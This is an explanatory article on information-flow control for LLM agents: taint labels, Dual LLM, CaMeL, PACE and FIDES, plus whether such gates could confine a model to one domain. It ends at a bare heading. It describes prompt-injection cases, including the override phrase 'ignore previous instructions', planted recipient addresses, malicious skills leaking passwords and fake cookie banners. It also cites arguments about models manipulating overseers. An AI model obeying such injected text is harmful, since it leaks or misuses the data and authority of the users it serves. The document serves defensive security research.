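# Information-flow control over tool outputs, and whether it can keep a language model's context within one domain

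## What do these designs control, and why restrict what a model reads?

Information-flow control is a family of computer security methods that govern where data may go after a program has read it. Ordinary access control decides who may open a file, but someone with permission can copy its contents into a new file and share that. Information-flow control keeps its restrictions on the contents even when they are copied. The ideas date from the 1970s, when military computers had to keep files of different secrecy levels apart. In the past few years, security researchers have applied them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. In the new designs, ordinary software between the model and its tools labels data and applies fixed rules to anything that carries a label.

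Researchers have so far built these designs mainly to defeat prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. In principle, the same methods could also limit a model to text on one subject when its developers want it to know little else, but researchers have explored this use much less. Both uses depend on how an agent handles text.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into text, so developers let it act by putting it inside a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out this loop as an algorithm. A program sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a structured request to use a tool, for example to read the three newest emails. The model can't run the tool itself, so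 the program parses the request, decides whether to carry it out, and adds whatever the tool returns (the tool output) to the conversation. The program then sends the whole conversation back to the model and repeats these steps until the model gives a final answer.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The program resends the conversation at every step, so an email that enters at the second step is still there at the ninth. The controller, which is the software that runs the tools, can refuse a call that the model requests, and it can change or withhold a tool output before the model reads it.

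*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent by writing a file or sending a message. Refusing calls matters most for execution tools, and withholding outputs for retrieval tools. The categories can overlap, though, since even a web search can leave a trace in a website's visitor statistics, as Costa and colleagues point out.

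### Prompt injection

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a malicious instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The controller fetches the emails and adds them to the context, which puts the attacker's instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model follows that instruction, it requests an ordinary send call, and a controller without further checks will run the call.

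Language models can obey instructions that a stranger has put in the text they read, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's input separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions and which are material to read. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

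Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. The same month, Boero (2026), in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, drew on five experts at a French security conference to describe the threat, which even the best models cannot yet fend off.

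Filters that scan incoming text for suspicious phrases, and classifiers trained on past attacks, stop crude attempts. But David C warns that blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" leaves endless paraphrases, and an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. A high detection rate on known attacks is therefore weak evidence about the next attack, which somebody may write specifically to evade the filter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) groups classifiers with special training and defensive instructions as probabilistic defenses, which lower the chance of a successful attack without a strong guarantee.

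The alternative is a deterministic check, whose result does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence. David C relays a simple version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. To apply this rule across a long conversation with many sources, a controller has to track where everything came from.

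### Labels, order and join

The labeling scheme comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). It has a finite set of labels, which Denning called security classes, and a relation that specifies where data with each label may go. In the notation that agent researchers now use, A ⊑ B means that data labeled A may flow into a place labeled B. Anything a program computes from one input labeled A and another labeled B gets the label A ⊔ B, called the join of A and B.

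If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C must hold, because a program that may copy data from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c* gains nothing new by copying it directly from *a* to *c*. The join of two labels must be the least label into which both may flow, so if A and B may each flow into C, their join may too. This is reasonable for most secrets, but it assumes that two pieces of data that are harmless apart are also harmless together. With the addition of a lowest label, for data that may go anywhere, the labels form a lattice.

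Agent designs mostly use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and in the simplest case public ⊑ secret. An integrity label records how far to trust the data, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Sandhu (1993) explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the usual integrity rule, due to Biba, mirrors the secrecy rule by letting information flow from high integrity to low but not from low to high. Putting untrusted data at the top therefore lets one rule ("data may only move upward") cover both labels.

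Pairing the two gives four labels. One pair may flow to another only if both halves may.

| Label | Example | May flow into places labeled |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the user's request | any of the four |
| trusted, secret | a record from a company database | trusted, secret; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | a page from the open web | untrusted, public; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, secret | a text that combines the record and the page | untrusted, secret |

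Data may not flow between the two middle labels in either direction. Moving the database record would put secret data in a public place, and moving the web page would put untrusted text in a trusted one.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the firm's sales with an industry average from the web and email the result to a colleague. The context starts as trusted and public. The agent queries the company database, and the label becomes

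(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (trusted, secret).

Then the agent reads a web page:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

Whatever the model writes next carries this last label, because the controller cannot determine which parts of the context shaped the output. One rule from Costa and colleagues permits a consequential call, such as sending an email, only when the decision to make it comes from a trusted context. Here the controller would refuse the call or ask the user.

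The same check stops the attack in the malicious email about the project. The email comes from an untrusted source, so the context becomes untrusted once the model has read it, and the send call fails the check whatever words the attacker chose. The model may still fall for the trick and request the call, but the design guarantees that the controller will not run it. Kolluri and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only if the data carry the right labels and the policies are correct. The worked example also shows a drawback, since the check blocked an email the user wanted to send. A join never lowers a label, so one untrusted page restricts the rest of the conversation. This is one reason for two-model designs, which keep untrusted text away from the model that plans.

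Labels can have more than two values. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about experimental support for these labels in GitHub Copilot CLI and Microsoft's agent framework, uses lists of permitted readers. In an example with no attacker, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya to Alex that previews sales figures, and then an email with a question from Marco, who does not yet have permission to see the figures. The join of two reader lists is their intersection, so a reply that draws on both emails carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the assistant may not send that reply to Marco on its own.

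Data can also leak without being copied. Denning's example is the line "if a = 0 then b := 0", where *b* starts at some other value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterward learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flows created by copying and computing. An agent creates an implicit flow whenever something it has read determines which tool it calls next.

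Mathematically, labels can represent things other than trust or secrecy. Denning described a system with medical, financial and criminal records in which each label is a set of subjects, and data may flow only to a place whose label includes all of the data's subjects. A file that mixes medical and financial information can therefore go only to places whose labels include both. A developer could use the same construction to let a model read about only one subject.

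### Why anyone would want a model that knows less

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. A model that never learned human behavior in detail should be far less able to trick people, and it could still bring large benefits by solving problems such as protein folding.

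*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fuller case for avoiding knowledge of people. It imagines an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people who inspect the design and find it convincing. If the AI has learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the AI may have designed it to please the inspectors rather than to serve the passengers. If the AI lacks that knowledge, the inspection is closer to an independent audit. The paper compares the AI to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score becomes a less reliable measure of knowledge of the subject as it rises. This argument is probably the strongest part of the case, because it does not assume that the AI has a hostile aim.

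Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could turn an intended task into the unlimited pursuit of some goal. If that happens, they think it is better for the goal to be solving puzzles than anything close to human preferences. Their toy example is an error that flips the sign of the goal, so that the system seeks the opposite of what people want. They also consider modeling people very close to manipulating them, because a good psychological model of an overseer shows which mistakes the overseer is likely to make.

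Neither text reports an experiment, and both describe difficulties with their proposals. Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best systems of this kind would pursue goals at odds with human interests. He doubts that confining them to science is enough to prevent this, because a model that considers only its own field could still create another model that looks beyond it. STEM AI also could not help researchers align later systems with human wishes, since its safety depends on not thinking about people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the isolation is never complete. A transit system is for human passengers, so even the task statement describes them, and abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

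The main reply is that a model kept ignorant of people is harder to oversee. Correcting a model's reasoning reveals a good deal about how people think and what they approve of, while grading only its results, such as whether a proof is valid, reveals little. Developers of such a model are therefore pushed toward grading results alone, and the model may then develop ways of reasoning that nobody can follow.

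It may be feasible to tell a model's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, and a supervisor could then treat any thought about people as a warning sign. Telling whether a model is using its understanding of people honestly or to manipulate them looks much harder. It is unclear which risk is greater, and the balance seems to depend on the task, since physics requires little knowledge of people and marketing requires a lot.

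Tools complicate the plan whichever side is right. STEM AI restricts what goes into training, but an agent also takes in information while it runs. A tool output can contain a fact that developers kept out of the training data, and models can use facts that they meet only in context. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video, but a literature search would expose even that AI to human text. Developers could leave the tools out, but then a scientific assistant could not look up papers.

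### A materials-science assistant

For example, developers might build an assistant for a materials laboratory. They filter its training data so that it starts with strong knowledge of physics and chemistry and little else, and they want it to learn nothing about companies, people or logistics. The assistant has three tools. A literature search returns passages from papers, a simulator predicts the properties of a material from its composition, and a supplier catalogue lists the powders and metals that the laboratory can buy. The developers adopt a domain-only rule, under which only information relevant to materials science may enter the assistant's context. A gate must apply this rule to each tool output, which it can admit, change or withhold before the assistant reads it.

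Suppose the researchers ask for a ceramic coating that stays stable at 1,200 °C and that they can make from commercially available powders. The search finds a useful paper on zirconia coatings, which includes the authors' names, their university and the company that paid for the work. The simulator returns a short table of numbers. The catalogue returns an entry for 99.9 percent pure zirconia powder, with the supplier's name, a price and a six-week delivery time. The assistant needs to know the purity and, arguably, that the powder is available, though availability is already partly a matter of logistics.

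None of this is an attack. The laboratory's own staff may have compiled the catalogue, and nothing in it is secret, so the entry is labelled "trusted, public" and may flow anywhere. Under subject labels like Denning's, the same entry would be labelled with materials, companies and logistics together. A model cleared only for materials could not read any of it, even the purity figure, unless someone first split the entry and labelled each field.

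## How do two-model designs and capabilities keep tool outputs away from the planner?

A model can sometimes use data without reading it. If the controller stores a tool output under a name, the model can use that name to put the output into an email or a calculation while the text stays out of its context. Simon Willison, a software developer, based a design for email assistants on this idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The best defense at the time was to ask the user to approve every risky action, but Willison expected people to start clicking "OK" to everything.

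### The Dual LLM pattern

The design has two language models and a controller. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns text, but it has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller stores tool outputs and the quarantined model's answers in variables such as $VAR1. The planner can use these variables in a request without seeing their contents.

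Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of their latest email.

| Step | What the controller does | What the planner has seen | What the quarantined model has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes on the user's request | The request | Nothing |
| 2 | Fetches the email at the planner's request and stores it as $VAR1 | The request and the name $VAR1 | Nothing |
| 3 | Forwards the planner's instruction to summarize $VAR1, with the email's text in place of the name | No change | The instruction and the whole email |
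| 4 | Stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the planner that the step is complete | The request and both names | The email and its own summary |
| 5 | Shows the user the planner's message, with the summary in place of $VAR2 | No change | No change |

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. Only the quarantined model reads the email, and it has no delete tool, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The planner has a delete tool, but none of the email's text enters its context.

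The protection therefore depends on what the quarantined model sends back to the planner. Willison's rule is that it must never send free text. He allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can discard any answer that isn't on the list. If the list is "invoice", "meeting" and "other", an attacker can cause a wrong choice but can't get a sentence through to the planner. According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a choice among *n* categories gives the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, so a list of eight categories allows at most three bits. The paper uses the term "endorsement" for the step that relabels such an answer as trusted.

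Willison also warns about chaining, the common practice of feeding one model's output into another. A malicious email can make the model that reads it repeat the malicious instruction in its summary, which the next model then reads. Passing the text through more quarantined models doesn't make it safe, so the controller has to treat the last output in the chain as just as untrusted as the original email.

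He himself called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner wastes all the effort. A summary written under an attacker's influence could still persuade the user to paste an encoded copy of their private data into a stranger's website. If the application displays images from any address, an image's address can carry the data out without the user doing anything.

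### A safe plan with corrupted data

The design also had a flaw that Willison had missed. Researchers at Google DeepMind found it, and Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner sensibly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model reads the notes to extract the address. If an attacker has planted a line in the notes that makes this model return the attacker's address, the controller stores that address as a variable and the last step sends the document there, even though the planner chose every step and none of them looks wrong.

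Control-flow integrity still holds in this case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the guarantee that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't cover the values that go into those calls.

Private data can escape in the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models 25 small agents in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Dongol compares each agent with one that has the same plan but a model that never obeys untrusted text, and counts a disclosure as a leak only if the second agent would not make it. The two-model design fails this test when the data carry no labels, because an injected instruction can make the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends out.

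### The confused deputy

Operating systems had a similar problem decades earlier. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

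The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting with authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy finds that each of the obvious repairs fails. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The staff kept adding clauses to the rules for opening files until the conditions required fourteen logical operators.

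Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits a particular use of it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't hand one over, so knowing the file's name would no longer be enough to make the compiler write to it.

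An email agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the user's authority over the mailbox and reads text from strangers, and a request to send a message looks the same whoever prompted it. Willison described the most dangerous prompt injections as confused deputy attacks in 2023. The example of Bob's address fits that description closely, because the attacker supplies only a destination and the agent uses its own authority to send the message there.

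### How CaMeL checks each value

Google DeepMind's answer to the flaw is CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It keeps the planner and the quarantined model, but the planner now writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting, the program would look roughly like this:

```
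email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. The email came from outside, so it is untrusted. The interpreter computed the address from the email, so the address is untrusted too. The planner wrote the body before anything untrusted arrived, so the body stays trusted.

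Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. Willison gives an example policy that always lets the program read the latest email, but lets it send a message only to a trusted recipient. The message goes out if the user's policies already accept the address; otherwise, the system can ask the user. If an attacker plants a false address in the email, the user now sees a confirmation prompt, whereas the older design would have sent the message.

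The capabilities in CaMeL are tags that record a value's source and who may read it. This is a looser use of the word than Hardy's, in which holding a capability is enough to grant permission. CaMeL instead uses a separate policy to decide what is allowed based on the tags. In practice, the tags serve nearly the same purpose as the labels in Denning's lattice.

Garby and colleagues show how much each half of the design contributes, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data that simulated assistants read. In 97 of 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that a legitimate plan would never include, so planning before reading any data is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only calls already in the plan, so stopping it depends on checking the data.

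The checks have drawbacks. Dongol's proofs show that a two-model agent with CaMeL-style tags is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the controller refuses to send any reply, including the honest one. Somebody also has to write the policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defenses with generated attacks, left CaMeL out of its trials on a newer benchmark because each set of tools would have needed its own extensive policies. Willison worries that users who face too many confirmation prompts will approve everything, the habit he wanted to avoid in 2023. CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it.

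CaMeL's planner works from the user's request alone, so the company hosting it never sees the tool outputs. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller, since extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, and that it could run on the user's own computer. This separation also matters for the domain-only rule, because the planner wouldn't receive information about suppliers or prices from tool outputs.

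### How much the planner reads in other designs

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate planning from untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns differ a lot in how much tool output they let a model read, and the table orders them from least to most.

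| Pattern | How it works | Tool output that reaches the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | None |
| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program that an interpreter runs | None, apart from censored error messages if the program fails |
| Dual LLM | The model calls tools and handles the results as variables | Names, and answers that pass a strict check |
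| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, and a later step combines the answers | Answers in a checked format, such as yes or no |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls and then carries them out | Possibly all of it, but too late to change the list |
| Context-minimization | The controller deletes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | The results, in full |

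The top row of the table describes a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, notes that such an agent can trigger actions but can't read an email or a web page. Context-minimization, in the bottom row, guards against malicious instructions in the user's own request. For example, a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The controller has the model turn the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

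Plan-then-execute can protect against prompt injection without restricting what enters the model's context, so it isn't enough to enforce a domain-only rule. For example, when a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the message but can't add a recipient or another step. However, the model may still read the entire calendar.

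A "checked format" can also let through more than it seems to. For a programming agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe, because an attacker could name a function run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance(), which fits within the limit and spells out a command for deleting files.

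### Capabilities for a planner that reads everything

Many agents hide nothing from the planner and load third-party tool descriptions and "skills" (reusable written instructions) straight into its context. In *PACE*, published in October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues present a capability system for these agents and argue that reviewing a skill before installing it can't settle whether it is safe. Their example is a skill for sending mail whose code always makes the same call, while its written instructions tell the model how to compose the message. A harmless version prescribes a fixed template, and a malicious one tells the model to copy in a password. Both versions have identical code, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading it.

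PACE checks each tool call immediately before it runs. It derives capabilities only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing that a web page, a skill or the model writes can create or widen one. Each capability has an expiry time and limits the purpose, resource, arguments, budget and how far the agent may delegate the task. One check breaks the proposed call into concrete effects, such as writing to a particular file, and requires a capability for each. Another keeps a graph of where data came from. If the graph contains a path from a secret or an untrusted source to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for a way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.

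Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. In 79 comparisons, each covering one kind of attack on one model, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the share of work completed by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. In a smaller trial, an automated attacker kept revising its attempts at 30 goals that the user had not authorized. It reached 21 of them against the undefended agent and none against PACE.

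These are strong numbers, but the tested version isn't the one the proofs describe. It can restore a call that the graph check has blocked if the capability check approves it. An experiment that tested the parts separately shows the reason for this. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, the graph check alone stopped every attack but cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The capability check alone also stopped every attack and kept the share at 64.6 percent. On another benchmark in the same experiment, the complete system halved the completion rate, from 66.7 to 33.3 percent, so the three-point figure probably depends on the mix of tasks. The graph also doesn't recognize a secret that the model has paraphrased.

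Other recent capability systems, like PACE, control what an agent does. *AgentCap* (2026) separates proposing an action from authorizing it, and a gateway verifies a capability before forwarding the call. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a language model drafts short-lived permissions for the current task, and a deterministic checker ensures that they only narrow what the user has authorized. A supplier's name could enter the context of any of these agents without triggering a check, as long as the next call was one the user had authorized.

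### What a planner can't do without reading results

The designs that do keep tool outputs from the planner have trouble with any task whose steps are in those outputs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that says "Please log in first". An ordinary agent reads the message and logs in. A planner that finished its program before the page loaded won't log in unless it guessed that it would need to. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark, require an agent to change its plan, so AgentDojo barely tests for this weakness.

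Foerster and colleagues designed a planner for agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. While the program runs, quarantined models describe the screen and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and about half of what the planner writes never runs. The method kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop tasks. An attacker still can't add a step, but a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement can steer the program into a branch that clicks on the advertisement.

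Garby and colleagues observed a workaround when they ran CaMeL without its policy checks. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't read the file, so it wrote a loop with a case for every tool, and the file's text determined which tools ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the tool calls, which the two-model design was supposed to prevent.

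Their own agent uses endorsement for such tasks. While writing the program, before it has read anything untrusted, the planner can mark a future result as trusted. Three of the sixteen banking tasks need this because the agent must read a file and then act on it, for example by paying a bill. But endorsement doesn't distinguish a real bill from a forged one. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and in both the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. In FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, the planner instead chooses one call at a time, and labels determine which results it may read.

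The materials-science assistant could do part of its job without its planner seeing any tool outputs. The planner might write a program that searches for papers on heat-resistant coatings, has a quarantined model extract each composition, runs the simulator on all of them, keeps those that stay stable at 1,200 °C and looks up the powders in the catalogue. The researchers would get a list, and the planner would never see a supplier's name. But the planner also couldn't notice that the failed coatings share an additive and propose a composition that no paper mentions, because the design hides the chemistry from it as well as the prices. The developers could give that reasoning to the quarantined model, which reads the papers in full, but then the same model would do the science and read the catalogue.

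## How do labels and taint tracking decide what the model may see?

In FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planner can read some tool results before it chooses the next call, unlike the planner in CaMeL. The controller uses taint tracking to decide which results the planner may read. It labels each tool output and passes the labels on to everything the agent computes from that output.

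### From a label to a refused call

A developer wraps each tool in a little code that labels whatever the tool returns, with either one label for the whole output or one for each field. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the amounts and dates can be trusted, but the descriptions are untrusted because the senders write them. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out labeled trusted and public.

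As in the earlier example of the sales figures, the model's reply gets the join of the labels of everything in its context. If the reply requests a tool call, the controller runs it only if the labels of the call and its arguments comply with a policy. The tool's output gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so untrusted text that the agent saves in a file is still untrusted when the agent opens the file again.

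A basic planner puts every tool output straight into the conversation, so one untrusted web page makes the rest of the run untrusted. Deleting the page later wouldn't be enough to restore trust, because the replies the model wrote after reading it also carry the page's label.

How much this matters depends on the policies. One, described earlier, allows a consequential call only from a trusted context. Another allows a call to send information only if everyone who will receive it may read it. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email that satisfies either policy, reasoning that a disclosure chosen in a trusted context is probably what the user wanted. They treat an email with an untrusted link as failing the second policy, since a link can carry data to whoever runs the website. So a basic planner can still send some emails after reading an untrusted page, but it can't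 transfer money or delete a file.

### Hiding fields behind variables

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping the more restricted parts of an output out of the conversation. Willison's design replaces untrusted text with a variable. FIDES does the same field by field, and only where a field would raise the context's label. Costa and colleagues call this step HIDE. In simplified form it looks like this:

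```
hide(value, label):
    if label is not at or below context_label:
        name = new_variable()
        memory[name] = (value, label)
        return name
    if value is a record or a list:
        return the same structure, with hide applied to each part
    return value
```

Everything that stays visible has a label at or below the context's, so adding the result to the conversation leaves the context's label unchanged. The planner can put a variable into a later call, and the controller then replaces it with the stored contents and their label. The decision to make a call can therefore have a different label from the call's arguments. For example, a policy for sending messages could require a trusted recipient but allow the body to come from a web search.

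In one test run, a user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, and add Alice to it. The channel names and messages are untrusted, so the planner sees only variables in their place. It requests the messages in each channel and gets back lists of variable names. One list is empty, so it passes the variable for that channel's name to the tool that adds Alice. The planner can complete the task without reading any channel name or message because HIDE leaves the lengths of the lists visible.

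Nothing in HIDE requires the labels to be about trust. In the materials laboratory, a developer could label each field of the supplier catalogue by subject and fix the context's label at {materials}. A label is then at or below the context's if it contains no other subject. For the zirconia powder, the planner would see roughly this:

```
material: zirconia powder
purity:   99.9 percent
supplier: #catalogue_0.supplier
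price:    #catalogue_0.price
delivery: #catalogue_0.delivery
```

The planner receives the purity but not the supplier's name. Its context still shows that powders have suppliers, prices and delivery times, because the field names are part of the structure. FIDES also builds its variable names from the tool and the field, which helps the model keep track of the variables. A developer who wanted to hide this information too would need neutral names.

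A bigger difference is that FIDES lets the planner read a hidden value. A tool called `inspect` puts the variable's contents into the planner's context, and the context's label then rises to match. This is reasonable for prompt injection, where the harm comes from what the agent does next, but under a domain-only rule the harm is done as soon as the model reads the text. Costa and colleagues treat queries to the model as harmless and check policies only before tool calls, but they point out that the controller could check every action the planner takes, including a query. A domain gate would need this stricter version, with a rule against sending the model any conversation whose label goes beyond the domain.

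### Releasing a yes-or-no answer

When the planner needs information about a hidden value to continue, it can query a quarantined model through a tool called `query_llm`. The planner supplies a question, the variables to read and a schema for the answer. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking any token that would violate it. If the schema is a boolean, the answer can only be true or false, whatever instructions the hidden text contains.

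The controller stores this answer in a new variable and adds the type to its label. The types have an order of their own, based on how much information a value can carry:

boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

An enumeration is a choice from a fixed list. A boolean carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a limited number of bits, and a string of text can carry any amount. A full label is now a pair, such as (untrusted, boolean), and the join works on each half separately:

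(untrusted, boolean) ⊔ (untrusted, string) = (untrusted, string).

A policy can accept (untrusted, boolean) where it would refuse (untrusted, string), because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. This exception is a form of endorsement, and its equivalent for secrecy is declassification. However, the join of two boolean labels is still boolean, so a planner that has read twenty yes-or-no answers has the same label as one that has read a single answer.

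Costa and colleagues demonstrate the method with an example in which a user asks the agent to read the three newest emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A basic planner would read the emails and then call the calendar tool from an untrusted context, which the strict policy forbids. FIDES instead completes the task in five steps.

| Step | Call | What the planner reads | Context afterward |
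|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three emails | The name of a variable | Trusted |
| 2 | Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, with a boolean as the answer | The name of a second variable | Trusted |
| 3 | Inspect the second variable | "True" | Untrusted, boolean |
| 4 | Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | The name of a third variable | Untrusted, boolean |
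| 5 | Create the event from the third variable | A confirmation | Untrusted, boolean |

If the answer in step 3 is false, the planner stops there. Otherwise, it has to call the calendar tool from a context that is no longer fully trusted, which the looser policy allows because the untrusted part is a single bit. The planner never reads the meeting details, which go from the quarantined model to the calendar through the controller.

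An attacker who writes one of the emails can still invent a meeting or choose who attends, since those details are untrusted strings. But the attacker can't make the planner forward the mailbox, because the planner receives only the word "true". To guard against fake meetings, a developer could also require trusted arguments, but then the agent could never create an event from a stranger's email.

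The planner could also ask for a choice among several jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. This makes the agent more flexible but gives the email's sender more influence over it. It's hard to say how well the releases work in practice, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests. They found it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. Garby and colleagues also object that someone looking at a particular run can't tell whether a released answer was the harmless exception the developer intended or a real leak.

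### Tasks that depend on the data

The meeting request needs a release because the right calls depend on what the emails say. Costa and colleagues turn this into a definition. A task consists of a request, a list of tools and a set *D* of possible starting states for the stored data, such as every mailbox the user might have. For each state *d*, let S(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

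⋂ S(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

If there is no such sequence, the task is data-dependent. Sending the three newest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because "read three emails, then send them" works for any mailbox. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, but the plan then needs a quarantined model to write the summary. The meeting request task is data-dependent, because it requires a calendar event only if the mailbox contains a request.

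The definition separates tasks that a planner can complete without seeing the data from those in which it must learn something from the data. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo by hand and classed 5 percent of the workspace tasks, about 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks as data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to fail most of these, because no label can show that the instructions in an untrusted file are the ones the user meant.

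The materials assistant's job includes both kinds of task. Looking up the price of a powder and adding it to the researchers' shopping list is data-independent, so the planner can do it with variables alone. Choosing the next composition to simulate depends on the last result, so the planner has to read that result. A domain-only rule allows this because the result is about materials. Tasks are difficult when a decision about materials depends on something outside the domain, such as when the planner has to choose a different powder because the first one is out of stock.

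### The released version

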